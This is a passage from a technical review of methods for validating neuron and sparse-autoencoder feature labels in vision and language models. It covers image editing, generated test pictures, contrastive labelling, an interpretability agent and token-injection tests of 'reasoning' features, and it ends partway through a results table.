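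Mu and Andreas showed that people could use the descriptions to make "copy-paste" adversarial examples, pictures in which a fragment copied from elsewhere changes the classifier's answer in a predictable way. As in an implant test, the description came before the edit. But a changed answer is indirect evidence about a neuron, because the fragment can also affect the answer through many other neurons. A failed edit would also be hard to interpret. Mu and Andreas searched for descriptions with a beam search, which keeps only a few candidates at each step, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that such a search may miss the best one. A better description of the same neuron might therefore have predicted the result.

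### Proposing a label, then removing the object

Generative image models can edit a photograph from a typed instruction. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) use such models to find labels for neurons and to test some of those labels.

LINE first measures the neuron's activation on 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then puts the names of the five best classes and five random ones on a scoreboard. A language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model tries to sum up the three best concepts in a more general one. LINE returns the concept with the highest score.

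For one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places, the search started with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model then proposed "parallel bars" (0.35) and "flat surface" (0.11), followed by "weightlifting" (1.46). Nothing in the later rounds scored higher, and the closing summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66, so "weightlifting" became the label. That label doesn't explain why pool tables scored higher than dumbbells. The neuron may have a second meaning, or it may respond to something that gyms and games rooms share. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to follow the highest-scoring path and neglect others.

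On average, the winning label came from the language model's proposals for a quarter of the neurons and from the original list for the rest. Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated 100 neurons in each of six networks. They also checked how well the labels predicted activation on ordinary photographs, using a vision-language model to rate how well each photograph matched the label. The ratings' correlation with activation averaged about 0.05, the highest of the four labelling methods they compared, and they take this as evidence that their labels fit the full range of activations. That seems generous for such a low correlation, though the ratings are a crude stand-in for activations and probably limit what any label could score. Joining the three best concepts into one label raised the average to about 0.07, so the single short labels were incomplete.

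The removal test starts from photographs that show the labelled object and strongly activate the neuron. The researchers give an image editor an instruction such as "Remove the volcano from the image" and compare the neuron's activation before and after. Activation fell to nearly zero for the neurons labelled "volcano" and "steam train". Removing or altering a barometer also reduced the activation of the "barometer" neuron.

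The three successes show that the method can give a clean result, but not how often LINE's labels would pass the test. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran it on what they call a random subset of neurons in one layer of one network, but they don't give the subset's size or an average fall in activation. They show a handful of neurons, including some failures. For one neuron, the editor failed to remove the object from two of the photographs. For another, most of the removals worked, but activation rose in one photograph out of six.

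The volcano result also doesn't establish that the neuron responds specifically to volcanoes, because removing a volcano from a photograph removes a mountain, and often smoke and a glow. A neuron for smoke could have produced the same fall in activation. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could remove only the smoke, or test the neuron on photographs of ordinary mountains. The test also uses photographs chosen for their high activation, and almost any change to such a photograph is likely to lower the activation. Removing a different object of similar size, such as a building in front of the volcano, would show how much of the fall comes from editing the photograph at all.

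### How the edit itself changes activation

When Zaigrajew and colleagues increased the number of edited images, they noticed that the editing tool sometimes returned a picture at a different resolution from the original. This could lower activation whether or not the object had been removed. They say that when a removal test fails, it is unclear whether the label is wrong or the edit has left artefacts.

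Generated pixels may lower a neuron's activation even if they look right to a person. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) tested neurons whose labels had already passed a check, using real photographs and counterparts made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. The neurons activated less on the generated pictures. In one setting, where the generator followed the structure of the real photograph, activation was higher for the real photograph in 68.1% of pairs. An edited photograph usually keeps more of the original than a generated counterpart does, so editing probably lowers activation too, though perhaps by less.

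If editing artefacts tend to lower activation, they bias addition and removal tests in opposite directions. When a dog is added, the artefacts can hide a real response, so a correct label may appear wrong. In a removal test, they can lower activation even if the feature doesn't respond to dogs, so a wrong label may appear correct. Passing a removal test alone is therefore fairly weak evidence for a label. A crude paste, however, will raise the activation of a feature that responds to hard edges.

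The quality of an edit also depends on the model used to make it. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tested a seal detector on edited photographs and compared four models for filling in the edited region. LaMa and FLUX.1-dev often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills. SDXL made photorealistic edits, but their quality varied. The study used Stable Diffusion, chosen by visual inspection of the results.

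It then reported the share of images in which the detector no longer found any seal and the average fall in the detector's confidence. A removal test on a feature could use the same two measures. An average fall of half in activation could mean that it halved in every photograph, or that it dropped to zero in half of them and did not change in the rest. The second pattern would suggest that the editor had failed in half the photographs, or that the feature has several meanings.

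### The effect of an unlikely background

Even a perfect edit can put an object somewhere it would rarely be. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how much this affects recognition. They removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, pasted objects from 918 classes into 260 of the resulting backgrounds, and tested 35 networks on the 953,862 composites.

Bersch and colleagues measured how badly an object and a background match using the last layer of ImageNet classifiers. This layer holds a list of weights for each class, and classes that the network treats as similar tend to have similar lists. They defined the distance between two classes as one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, and averaged it over ten networks after putting the networks on a common scale. For each background, they then ranked all the classes by their distance from the class of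 the object that had originally been there.

Accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew. It was on average 14.5 percentage points lower in the 25 farthest ranks than in the 25 nearest, and the drop for individual networks ranged from about 9 to 19 points. Suppose a feature for dogs fires exactly when the network recognises a dog, and the network recognises 80% of the dogs pasted into closely related scenes. If accuracy fell by the average amount, the feature would fire for about 65% of the dogs in the least related scenes. The label would be equally correct in both cases, but its measured sensitivity would differ by about 15 points because of the choice of host scene.

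This is only a guide because Bersch and colleagues measured the final answer, not the activation of labelled features. They did look inside five networks, all vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. In some errors, many patches still pointed to the right object, so a feature read at those patches might fire normally despite the wrong answer. But in the network they studied most closely, most of the extra errors at larger distances were cases where few patches pointed to the object, and a correctly labelled feature could easily be inactive in those cases.

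Faulty pasting does not seem to explain the decline. Bersch and colleagues chose positions and sizes without regard to distance, and a fall of 9.9 points remained after they adjusted for position, size and the difficulty of particular backgrounds and cut-outs. They also measured the jump in brightness and colour at the object's edge on a separate sample of 30,000 composites, and accounting for it barely changed the trend.

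Pasted edges could still do harm. The analysis compares composites only with other composites, all of which have pasted edges, so any harm common to all of them would not show up in the trend. Bersch and colleagues say that part of the gap between the original photographs and even the best-matched composites may come from scaling, insertion and leftover artefacts. They also varied each object's brightness at random, by up to 10%, rather than matching it to the light in the scene. The 14.5 points therefore estimate the effect of the background alone, and edges and lighting could add to it.

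A blank background doesn't avoid the problem. When Bersch and colleagues placed objects on plain black, plain white or noise, accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. From the background alone, with the object removed, six representative networks still named the object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A feature for dogs might similarly keep firing on a park after the dog is removed, in which case a removal test would understate how much the feature responds to dogs.

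### Designing around these problems

One remedy is to give the added object a plausible size and position, light it from the same side as the rest of the photograph, and blend its edges so that no seam is visible. Someone should inspect the results. Bersch and colleagues made their empty backgrounds under human supervision because automatic filling often produced repeated textures, impossible structures or remains of the object. The unedited photograph should also go through the same software and be saved at the same resolution, so that processing alone can't produce a difference between it and the edited version.

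A researcher can measure how much pasting itself weakens a feature's response by cutting a dog out of a photograph and pasting it back in the same place. If the feature's activation falls from 3.0 to 2.4, pasting alone has reduced the response by a fifth, and a weak response to dogs pasted into other photographs is less surprising. This check measures the effects of edges and processing but not of mismatched lighting or background, because the dog is still in its original scene.

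Using several hosts matters more than finding a perfect one. Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy fell with distance on average, but it rose for 76 of their 260 backgrounds. These exceptions were more often scenes with people or buildings, while natural scenes mostly made unrelated objects harder to recognize. A researcher using a single host could have found either pattern. Intuition about which objects belong in which scenes is also a poor substitute for measurement. When Bersch and colleagues ranked the same composites by distance in WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, accuracy first fell and then rose again.

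It makes sense to include both likely and unlikely host images and report the results for each. In a likely host, such as a park, the feature may already be partly active before the dog is added, leaving less room for it to rise. In an unlikely host, such as an operating theatre, the background may suppress a real response to the dog. A feature that responds to dogs in both settings passes a harder test than one that responds only in parks.

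Adding and removing the object also complement each other because they have different biases. The combinations below apply when someone has checked the edits by eye.

| Adding a dog to new scenes | Removing the dog from its own scene | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rises | Activation falls | The feature responds to dogs or to something that comes with every dog, such as fur |
| No change | Activation falls | The pasted dogs are unconvincing, or the removal also took out a rival cue, such as a lead |
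| Activation rises | No change | The rest of the scene is enough to keep the feature active |
| No change | No change | The label is probably wrong |

If activation falls when a dog is removed from a photograph but doesn't rise when the dog is added to a new scene, the researcher can test why. Moving the dog and its lead into the new scene together, and then separately, would show whether the lead matters. If none of these produces a response, the researcher can paste both back into the original photograph. A normal response there would suggest that the new scene had prevented activation earlier, and a weak one would suggest that the pasting had.

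## Generating whole images from the label

A text-to-image generator draws a complete picture from the label. Pasting a dog into a street photograph instead requires a good cut-out, a suitable street and an editor that leaves no marks, but it lets the researcher use the same photograph without the dog as a control. A generated picture of a dog also differs from its control in background, lighting and style, so the result depends heavily on what else the generator draws.

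### From label to score

Kopf and colleagues published CoSy (Concept Synthesis), a method for scoring labels this way, in 2024. It puts the label into a prompt, by default "realistic photo of a close up of [label]", and uses Stable Diffusion XL to generate 50 images. The network under study then processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation photographs from the dataset it was trained on. Finally, CoSy compares the neuron's activations on the two sets.

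One comparison is the AUC. The other is the *mean activation difference*, or MAD. If the generated pictures have a mean activation of $\bar b$, and the controls have a mean of $\bar a$ and a standard deviation of $s_a$, then

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{s_a}$$

For example, if the controls average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the generated pictures average 0.8, the MAD is 6. AUC reaches its maximum of 1 once every generated picture scores higher than every control, but MAD can keep growing, so it can still distinguish between two labels that both have an AUC of 1.

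The wording of the prompt affects how closely generated pictures resemble real ones. Kopf and colleagues compared generated pictures with real photographs of the same 50 ImageNet classes using CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into vectors so that matching ones lie close together. The average similarity was 0.72 for the close-up prompt and 0.64 for "a painting of". For networks that recognise scenes, they switched to "photo of", which scored only slightly higher than the close-up prompt (0.64 against 0.63).

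### Checks on neurons of known class

An image classifier has one output neuron for each class, so the right label for that neuron is the class name. Kopf and colleagues checked their scores on 50 such neurons in each of four networks. For ResNet18, the true labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46, while random labels had 0.47 and −0.11. In the other three networks, the average AUC was 0.99 for true labels and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. Changing the generator's random seed had little effect on the AUC, which averaged 0.998 over six classes and ten seeds.

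The same generator makes the pictures for random labels, so their near-chance scores are also evidence that using generated images does not, on average, change these neurons' activations much. The scores vary widely between neurons, though. For ResNet18, the random labels' AUC had a standard deviation of 0.21. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one random label in six would score above 0.68, so an AUC of 0.7 for a single label is weak evidence that the label is right.

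This is also an easy test, because a random label for the "coffee mug" neuron might be "leatherback turtle", whereas real labelling mistakes usually confuse things that occur together. A scoring method could pass this check and still give a high score to the label "spider" for a neuron that actually responds to webs.

Kopf and colleagues found that generated pictures activated the output neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* found the opposite for hidden neurons (see the previous section). The two studies looked at different layers and generated their pictures differently. A close-up fills the frame with the object, which could offset any activation a neuron loses because the pixels are generated. Whatever the reason, a small difference between a label's scores on generated pictures and on photographs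 shouldn't count for or against the label.

### Ranking the labelling methods

Kopf and colleagues then compared three labelling methods on hidden neurons, whose correct labels are unknown. MILAN writes a free-form description of the image regions that activate a neuron most. CLIP-Dissect picks a label from a list, here the 20,000 most common English words plus the dataset's class names. INVERT picks the class name whose photographs the neuron best separates from those of other classes. The table gives average AUCs for 50 randomly chosen neurons in the second-to-last layer of each network.

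| Network and training photographs | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has the highest AUC, or ties for it, in five of the six rows, but it chooses its labels by maximising AUC, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour it. CLIP-Dissect leads on MAD in five of the six. I would not conclude much from how these two methods rank against each other.

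MILAN's last place is clearer, but it is harder to interpret because MILAN tends to produce labels such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which a generator cannot easily draw. Its low scores therefore reflect the generator's limits as well as the quality of the labels.

Scores also fell in the earlier layers of ResNet18. The neurons there seem to detect simple visual patterns, yet the labelling methods gave them complicated descriptions, so the low scores were probably accurate. But a correct label that the generator could not draw would have scored just as low.

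Some later methods use generated pictures to choose the label as well as to test it. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) uses them to choose a neuron's final label, and LINE, the search method from the previous section, keeps the concept whose pictures activate the neuron most. Such methods have an advantage when scored with CoSy, for the same reason that INVERT has one when scored with AUC. A fairer comparison would score them on real photographs, or at least on pictures from a different generator.

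The control set can also include images expected to suppress the neuron, rather than only random photographs. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, describes the images that excite a neuron most and those that suppress it most. It then generates new images from the descriptions and tests the predictions on a "digital twin", a computer model of the neurons. The test can then also fail if the images meant to suppress a neuron don't suppress it.

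### SemanticLens and Contrastive Semantic Projection

CoSy leaves open where a good label comes from. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, start from the photographs that activate a neuron most. They crop each one to the part that matters to the neuron, turn it into a vector $\phi(x)$ with a model such as CLIP, and average the vectors:

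$$\boldsymbol\vartheta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi(x_k)$$

A candidate label $t$ also becomes a vector, $\phi(t)$. Its score is its similarity to the neuron's average, minus the similarity of an "empty" text $t_0$ that names no concept:

$$s(t) = \cos(\boldsymbol\vartheta, \phi(t)) - \cos(\boldsymbol\vartheta, \phi(t_0))$$

Each neuron gets the label with the highest score, or no label if no score reaches a threshold. For a given neuron, the subtracted term is the same for every label, so it affects whether the highest score reaches the threshold but not which label has that score.

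Because this score uses only the neuron's top photographs, a rival cue can still score higher than the correct one. If a neuron responds to cartons and its top photographs mostly show cats sitting in cartons, "cat" could easily score higher than "carton".

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, try to prevent this by adding photographs on which the neuron is weak. For each top photograph $x^+$, they find the most similar photograph $x^-$, as judged by CLIP, that activates the neuron below its average. They then subtract what the two have in common:

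$$\mathbf{v} = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

The vectors have length 1, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much to subtract. The method adds up the resulting vectors, giving more weight to photographs with higher activation, and picks the label closest to the sum.

A toy case with two dimensions, "carton" and "cat", shows the effect. Suppose a photograph of a cat in a carton has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and a similar photograph of a cat without a carton has (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" scores 0.6. The overlap between the two vectors is 0.8, so with $\gamma = 1$ the result is (0.6, 0) and "carton" scores higher. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the result is (0.6, 0.4), and "carton" still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

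To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues generate pictures from them, as in CoSy, but replace MAD with *diffusion mean activation*, or DMA:

$$\text{DMA} = \frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(\tilde x_m)}{\max_{x} f(x)}$$

DMA divides the neuron's average activation on $M$ generated pictures by its highest activation on any photograph in the dataset. This avoids the near-zero denominators that MAD can have for SAE features. But a single odd photograph can set the maximum, and a neuron that fires strongly on everything gets a high DMA whatever its label. Because of the second problem, Bouanani and colleagues also report AUC, with 500 random photographs as controls.

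They tested neurons from two ResNets and features from two SAEs, taking the 200 units with the highest mean activation from each. With a fixed list of candidate labels, their method raised the average DMA on ResNet-50 from 28.2% with SemanticLens to 34.4%. The rise on ResNet-101 was smaller, from 35.3% to 37.1%. The relative gain, averaged over all the units and candidate lists, was 14% over SemanticLens and 6% over CLIP-Dissect. Adding candidate labels from a vision-language model that was given both sets of photographs raised the ResNet-50 average to 41.2%.

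Linear Explanations, which fits labels to the whole range of activations, did better on a third measure, the correlation with activation on real photographs. It scored 27.6%, against 24.2% for Bouanani and colleagues' method with the fixed list. Their method seems better at naming what strongly activates a neuron than at predicting its weaker responses.

I find the individual examples more convincing than the averages. For one SAE feature, the other methods produced the label "spider" or "garden spider", because nearly all of its top photographs contain a spider. Generated pictures of spiders barely activated the feature. The contrastive method produced "spider web", and generated pictures of webs activated the feature strongly. Comparing two rival labels on the same feature this way is much closer to an implant test than comparing one label with random photographs.

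The subtraction can also go too far. The photographs that most activate one feature show elephants, and the similar photographs that activate it only weakly show other animals in the same surroundings. With $\gamma = 1$, the method subtracted so much of what animals have in common that it chose "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it chose "African elephant".

The same problem was worse for skin lesions, where the two sets of images had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector only 0.28 times as long as the original. With the fixed list of labels, full subtraction scored 12.2% on the correlation measure, below the 18.3% for SemanticLens. The milder setting scored highest, at 25.3%, after a vision-language model added candidate labels based on both sets.

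### An agent that designs its own test images

All of these methods set the test before any results are in. A person investigating a neuron would look at the first results and decide what to try next. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) automates this process with MAIA, a vision-language model that can run experiments on another network. MAIA's tools can find the photographs that activate a neuron most, generate new pictures and edit existing ones.

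*AnyBottle* (2026), which uses MAIA to label features, prints a short version of the agent's instructions. The agent writes short programs that call the tools, with one to three prompts or edits at a time. One tool returns the neuron's activation on each picture and a map of where in the picture it was active. The agent revises its hypotheses after each result and gives a description and a label when it is "confident", or after at most 25 rounds.

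For the feature in the earlier worked example, an agent could start with generated pictures of dogs, notice that only those with leads score highly, and then ask the editor to remove the lead from one picture and the dog from another. This would combine the freedom to generate new pictures with comparisons between pictures that differ only by an edit. It would also find rival cues that nobody had listed beforehand.

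The same freedom makes the agent's confidence hard to interpret, because the agent chooses the tests, reads the results and decides when to stop, all from a handful of pictures. As with any search over many implants, the final label needs to be tested on new pictures.

MAIA's performance also depends on the model it runs on. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which ran MAIA with GPT-4o, about ten neurons from a ResNet and 20 from a vision transformer had no description after the first run and needed a second run. The open models tested in that paper often failed to write working code or lost track of the images in long prompts. Some of this has since improved. The instructions in *AnyBottle* are for models that run locally, and *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) changed the interface so that an agent can write several blocks of code for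 one experiment and reuse results from earlier experiments.

### Generated pairs as evidence for writing a label

Generated pictures can also help earlier, when a model is writing the label. A model shown two pictures that differ only in the concept should be less likely to name something that only appears alongside it. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, tested this on computer-rendered faces, microscope images of head and neck tumours, and satellite images.

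They made the pairs by changing the network's internal vector for an image and turning the result back into a picture. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the vector, $\mathbf{v}$ the feature's direction and $a(\mathbf{z})$ the strength of the feature along that direction. To bring the strength to a target $a^*$, they compute

$$\mathbf{z}^* = \mathbf{z} + \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}\,\bigl(a^* - a(\mathbf{z})\bigr)$$

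They do this once with a high target and once with a low one, and an image generator they call ConceptDecoder produces a picture from each vector. For a feature that responds to glasses, the two pictures should show much the same face with and without glasses.

A language model that can read images, GPT-4.1, then saw a set of pictures with the feature and a set without it, and wrote a label for the difference. The scoring stage applied the detection test to images: GPT-4.1 judged whether the label fitted each of up to 200 other images, half of which activated the feature. The generated pairs were therefore evidence for writing the label. The score measured whether a model could predict the feature's activation from that label, not how the feature responds to generated pictures. It is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (how many of the images judged to fit the label activate the feature)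 and recall $R$ (how many of the activating images the judge finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives average F1 scores in per cent, where guessing would give about 50. "Similar real images" are real images close to the version of the vector with the feature turned down. Meissen and colleagues measured closeness in two ways, and the table shows both results.

| Images without the feature | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
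|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random real images | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images | 58.6 / 59.7 | 64.1 / 63.4 | 61.7 / 61.8 |
| Generated pairs | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Compared with random images, generated pairs improved the labels for faces by 1.3 points but worsened them by 7.9 points for tissue and 4.4 for satellite images. In both of the worse cases, the model would have done better with no negative images. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of concept involved. An editor can add or remove local features such as glasses and hats, but features in tissue and satellite images are often properties of the whole picture, such as "dense cellular architecture", and changing them means replacing the picture.

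Their explanation is plausible and fits another result. When they fed the generated pictures back into the network, the vectors matched the originals better for satellite images (similarity 0.84) than for faces (0.75). So poor image generation is probably not the main reason the pairs failed on satellite images, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

The gain for faces is larger than the 0.6 points that the random choice of test images could explain, but it depended on which model wrote the labels. When the open model Qwen3-VL wrote them, random images scored 66.9 and generated pairs scored 64.7. I think the result shows that generated pairs can help with faces, but not that they generally do.

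The two approaches also succeeded on partly different features. Of the 512 face features, 116 had an F1 above 0.75 with both approaches, 60 only with random images, and 54 only with generated pairs. For 281 features, more than half, neither approach reached 0.75. Picking the better label for each feature would raise the average to 72.1, but some of that rise comes from picking the higher of two noisy scores, so fresh images would probably give a lower average.

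Similar real images performed poorly, which seems to contradict Bouanani and colleagues, who found that such images improved labels. But Bouanani and colleagues mainly compared them with using no negative images, and Meissen and colleagues found that random negatives also worked better than none on all three datasets. The two teams also chose similar images in different ways. Meissen and colleagues suspect that real images differing only in the target concept are rare. If so, the nearest available image would differ in other ways too and mislead the model.

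They checked the F1 score itself on 14 face attributes with known correct labels. The correct labels averaged 88.2, labels written from generated pairs 87.5, and labels written from random images 85.2. The last group included "Dark/Black Lipstick" for red lipstick and "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)" for dark hair, so a set of labels can have a high average score even when some of them name the wrong thing.

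Meissen and colleagues also show why this can happen. Suppose a feature tracks spider webs with precision and recall both equal to $\varphi$, and its label is "spider". Suppose too that a share $c$ of images with webs contain spiders, and the same share of images with spiders contain webs. If the feature's mistakes have nothing to do with whether a spider is present, the precision measured for "spider" is roughly

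$$P(\text{spider}\mid\text{fires}) \approx P(\text{spider}\mid\text{web})\,P(\text{web}\mid\text{fires}) = c\,\varphi$$

The recall is the same, so the F1 score is also $c\,\varphi$. With $c = 0.9$ and $\varphi = 0.95$, the wrong label scores about 0.86. A correct label for a less accurate feature could get the same score. Pictures of spiders without webs would distinguish the two cases.

### When the picture does not match the label

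A generated test only works if the pictures show what the label means. The generator may not have learned the concept, or it may match the words to the wrong meaning. Given "elephant tree", it could produce an elephant next to a tree, and the wrong label from the earlier example would then pass. Kopf and colleagues reply that a researcher can check what the generator was trained on and how well it performs. Looking at the pictures is simpler, and a person can check 50 of them in a minute or two.

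Typical surroundings are harder to spot because the pictures look right. A generator trained mostly on pictures of dogs on grass will tend to draw dogs on grass, so grass remains a rival cue, and random controls do not reveal it. A tester can also generate the rival cue alone, such as an empty lawn, and compare the two scores. Or the tester can generate dogs in places where they are uncommon, which has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

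Broad labels raise a related difficulty. Kopf and colleagues generated pictures for "pug" and "ladybug" and for each wider category above them, up to "entity". The pictures for wider categories were no more varied than those for narrow ones. Fifty pictures for "animal" may show only a few kinds, so the score depends on which kinds the generator happens to produce. Naming many animals in separate prompts would test the label more fairly.

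Kopf and colleagues argue that when the generator handles an abstract label poorly, the label is partly at fault, because an explanation should be easy for a person to understand. This is a fair criticism of "similar patterns", which gives a reader almost no information, but not of "white areas", which anyone can understand and which may be exactly what a neuron in an early layer detects. For labels like "white areas", the researcher can make the test images with ordinary drawing software instead.

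Some concepts have no clear opposite. Meissen and colleagues ask what the counterpart of "open water" would be. Replacing the water with forest, sand or ice gives three different comparisons, and a feature for smooth dark surfaces might pass the first comparison and fail the last. CoSy instead compares with random photographs, but that only shows that the feature responds more strongly to water than to most other things. Using several replacements and reporting each separately would be more informative than picking a single opposite.

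Some fields have no usable generator. Bouanani and colleagues had none for skin lesions, so they had to rely on correlations with real images. If the web has enough photographs of the concept, a researcher can search for them by label instead. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* accepts a label if at least 80% of the photographs found this way activate the neuron above a threshold, and if a rank-based significance test shows that they activate it more than other images do. These photographs have no generator artefacts, but they still show the concept in its usual surroundings.

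## Inserting words and ideas into text

Inserting a word into a sentence avoids most of the problems of editing photographs, such as visible seams, mismatched lighting and changes in resolution. But a language model processes each word in the context of the words before it, so one inserted word can change what the model computes for the rest of the passage. Many labels in language models also name ideas, such as "reasoning", that are hard to add to a text without adding the words that usually express them.

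### Sentences written from the label

The simplest test is to write sentences that the label covers and check whether the feature fires on them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied this test in 2023 to labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The audit covered 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, among the best in the collection. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one into a sentence. The auditors also searched a large body of text for words that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fitted the label.

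On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the words that made them fire fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday. Another, whose label was about four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003. Neurons with higher simulation scores did no better (the correlation was −0.1), although a correlation is hard to detect when every score lies between 0.8 and 1.

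An example from the audit shows how overly broad labels get high scores. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score came from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts will include it only about 0.5% of the time, so the mistake almost never affects the score. Testing the neuron on a sentence written to include "2001" reveals the mistake immediately.

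The auditors also combined neurons using a small trained classifier. The 16 neurons with the most similar labels predicted the concept with an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for a single neuron. But 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of the improvement seems to come from fitting more neurons, regardless of their labels.

Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, turned the same idea into a scoring method called SASC. A language model writes text from a candidate label, and the score is the difference between the response to that text and the response to unrelated text. The clarity score in Puri and colleagues' FADE works in much the same way. A low score on either can mean that the label is wrong, or that it is right but the feature responds to the concept only some of the time.

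### Text written without a label

The sensitivity test from Tian and colleagues can separate these causes because a language model writes the new texts from a feature's activating examples instead of its label. In preliminary trials, they also gave the model an automated label, and the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they think the labels were sometimes too general.

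Running both kinds of test on the same feature is more informative than running either alone. The FADE feature for "under someone's belt" should fire on new text written from its examples, because they share the expression, so its failure to fire on other text about belts is a problem with its label, "belt". If a feature misses much of the text from both sources, the feature itself probably fires inconsistently, and rewording the label to cover the same concept will not help.

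This reasoning assumes that the new text is of the same kind as the examples. In the human check, the judges rated 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their features, and called only one unrelated to the examples. They also put all 16 texts written for a different feature in the two lowest categories, so they could tell a bad match from a good one. The failed texts got the top rating almost as often as the 24 real ones, but the sample is small enough that the true gap could be as large as about 20 points. One of the judges was also an author, though the judging was blind.

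Some misses come from the way the test works. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word meant to activate the feature, and these texts failed more often. Eight features with interpretability scores above 0.9 never fired on the new text, and Tian and colleagues suspect that three of them failed because too few tokens came before the word. An implant test on text should therefore put some ordinary words before the implant.

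Sensitivity also falls as SAEs get larger. On one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues found this decline in all seven SAE designs they compared, and it remained when they adjusted for how often features fire. Their filtering removed 79% of features from the largest SAEs and 51% from the smallest, but changing the cut-off did not alter the trend.

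If a feature labelled "dog" in a very large SAE does not activate on a sentence about a dog, the model may still represent the dog through a neighbouring feature. The failed implant shows that the label is too broad for that feature, but not that the SAE has missed the concept.

### Candidate features for reasoning

Weekdays and years are easy to test because a few words can express them. Ma and colleagues tested a harder kind of claim, that certain features represent reasoning. Several research teams had looked for such features by comparing activations on step-by-step problem solving with activations on other text, and had interpreted the features with the largest differences as reasoning features. But step-by-step text also contains many words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature for any of these words would show a difference too.

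Ma and colleagues chose their candidates the same way. They took reasoning texts from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of general questions with written-out reasoning, and used ordinary web text for comparison. They drew 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation on each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d and kept the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection. A candidate also needed an AUC of at least 0.6 and a p-value of at most 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction.

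The candidates separated the two kinds of text, with an average d between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments. But within the same layer of the same Gemma-3 model, the top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. A feature that tracked reasoning in general should be on both lists. The low overlap suggests that many candidates track the subject or style of one collection.

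### Injecting a few words

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues averaged the activation at every occurrence of each token in the reasoning texts and ranked the tokens. They then inserted three of the ten highest-ranked tokens into web text that contains no reasoning. They placed the tokens at the start, scattered them through the text, substituted them for random words or added them as a comma-separated list. In other versions, they inserted sequences of two or three tokens, or tokens together with the words that usually come before them. They used eight strategies in all, with 500 unedited and 500 edited texts.

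They class each feature by its strongest response. If the rise is statistically significant, the feature is "token-driven" when the effect is large by the usual cut-offs for d, "partially token-driven" when it is medium and "weakly token-driven" when it is small. All other features are "context-dependent". The table gives the number of features in each class, out of 100, for five of the settings.

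| Model, layer and reasoning texts | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27, mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16, mathematics | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19, general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
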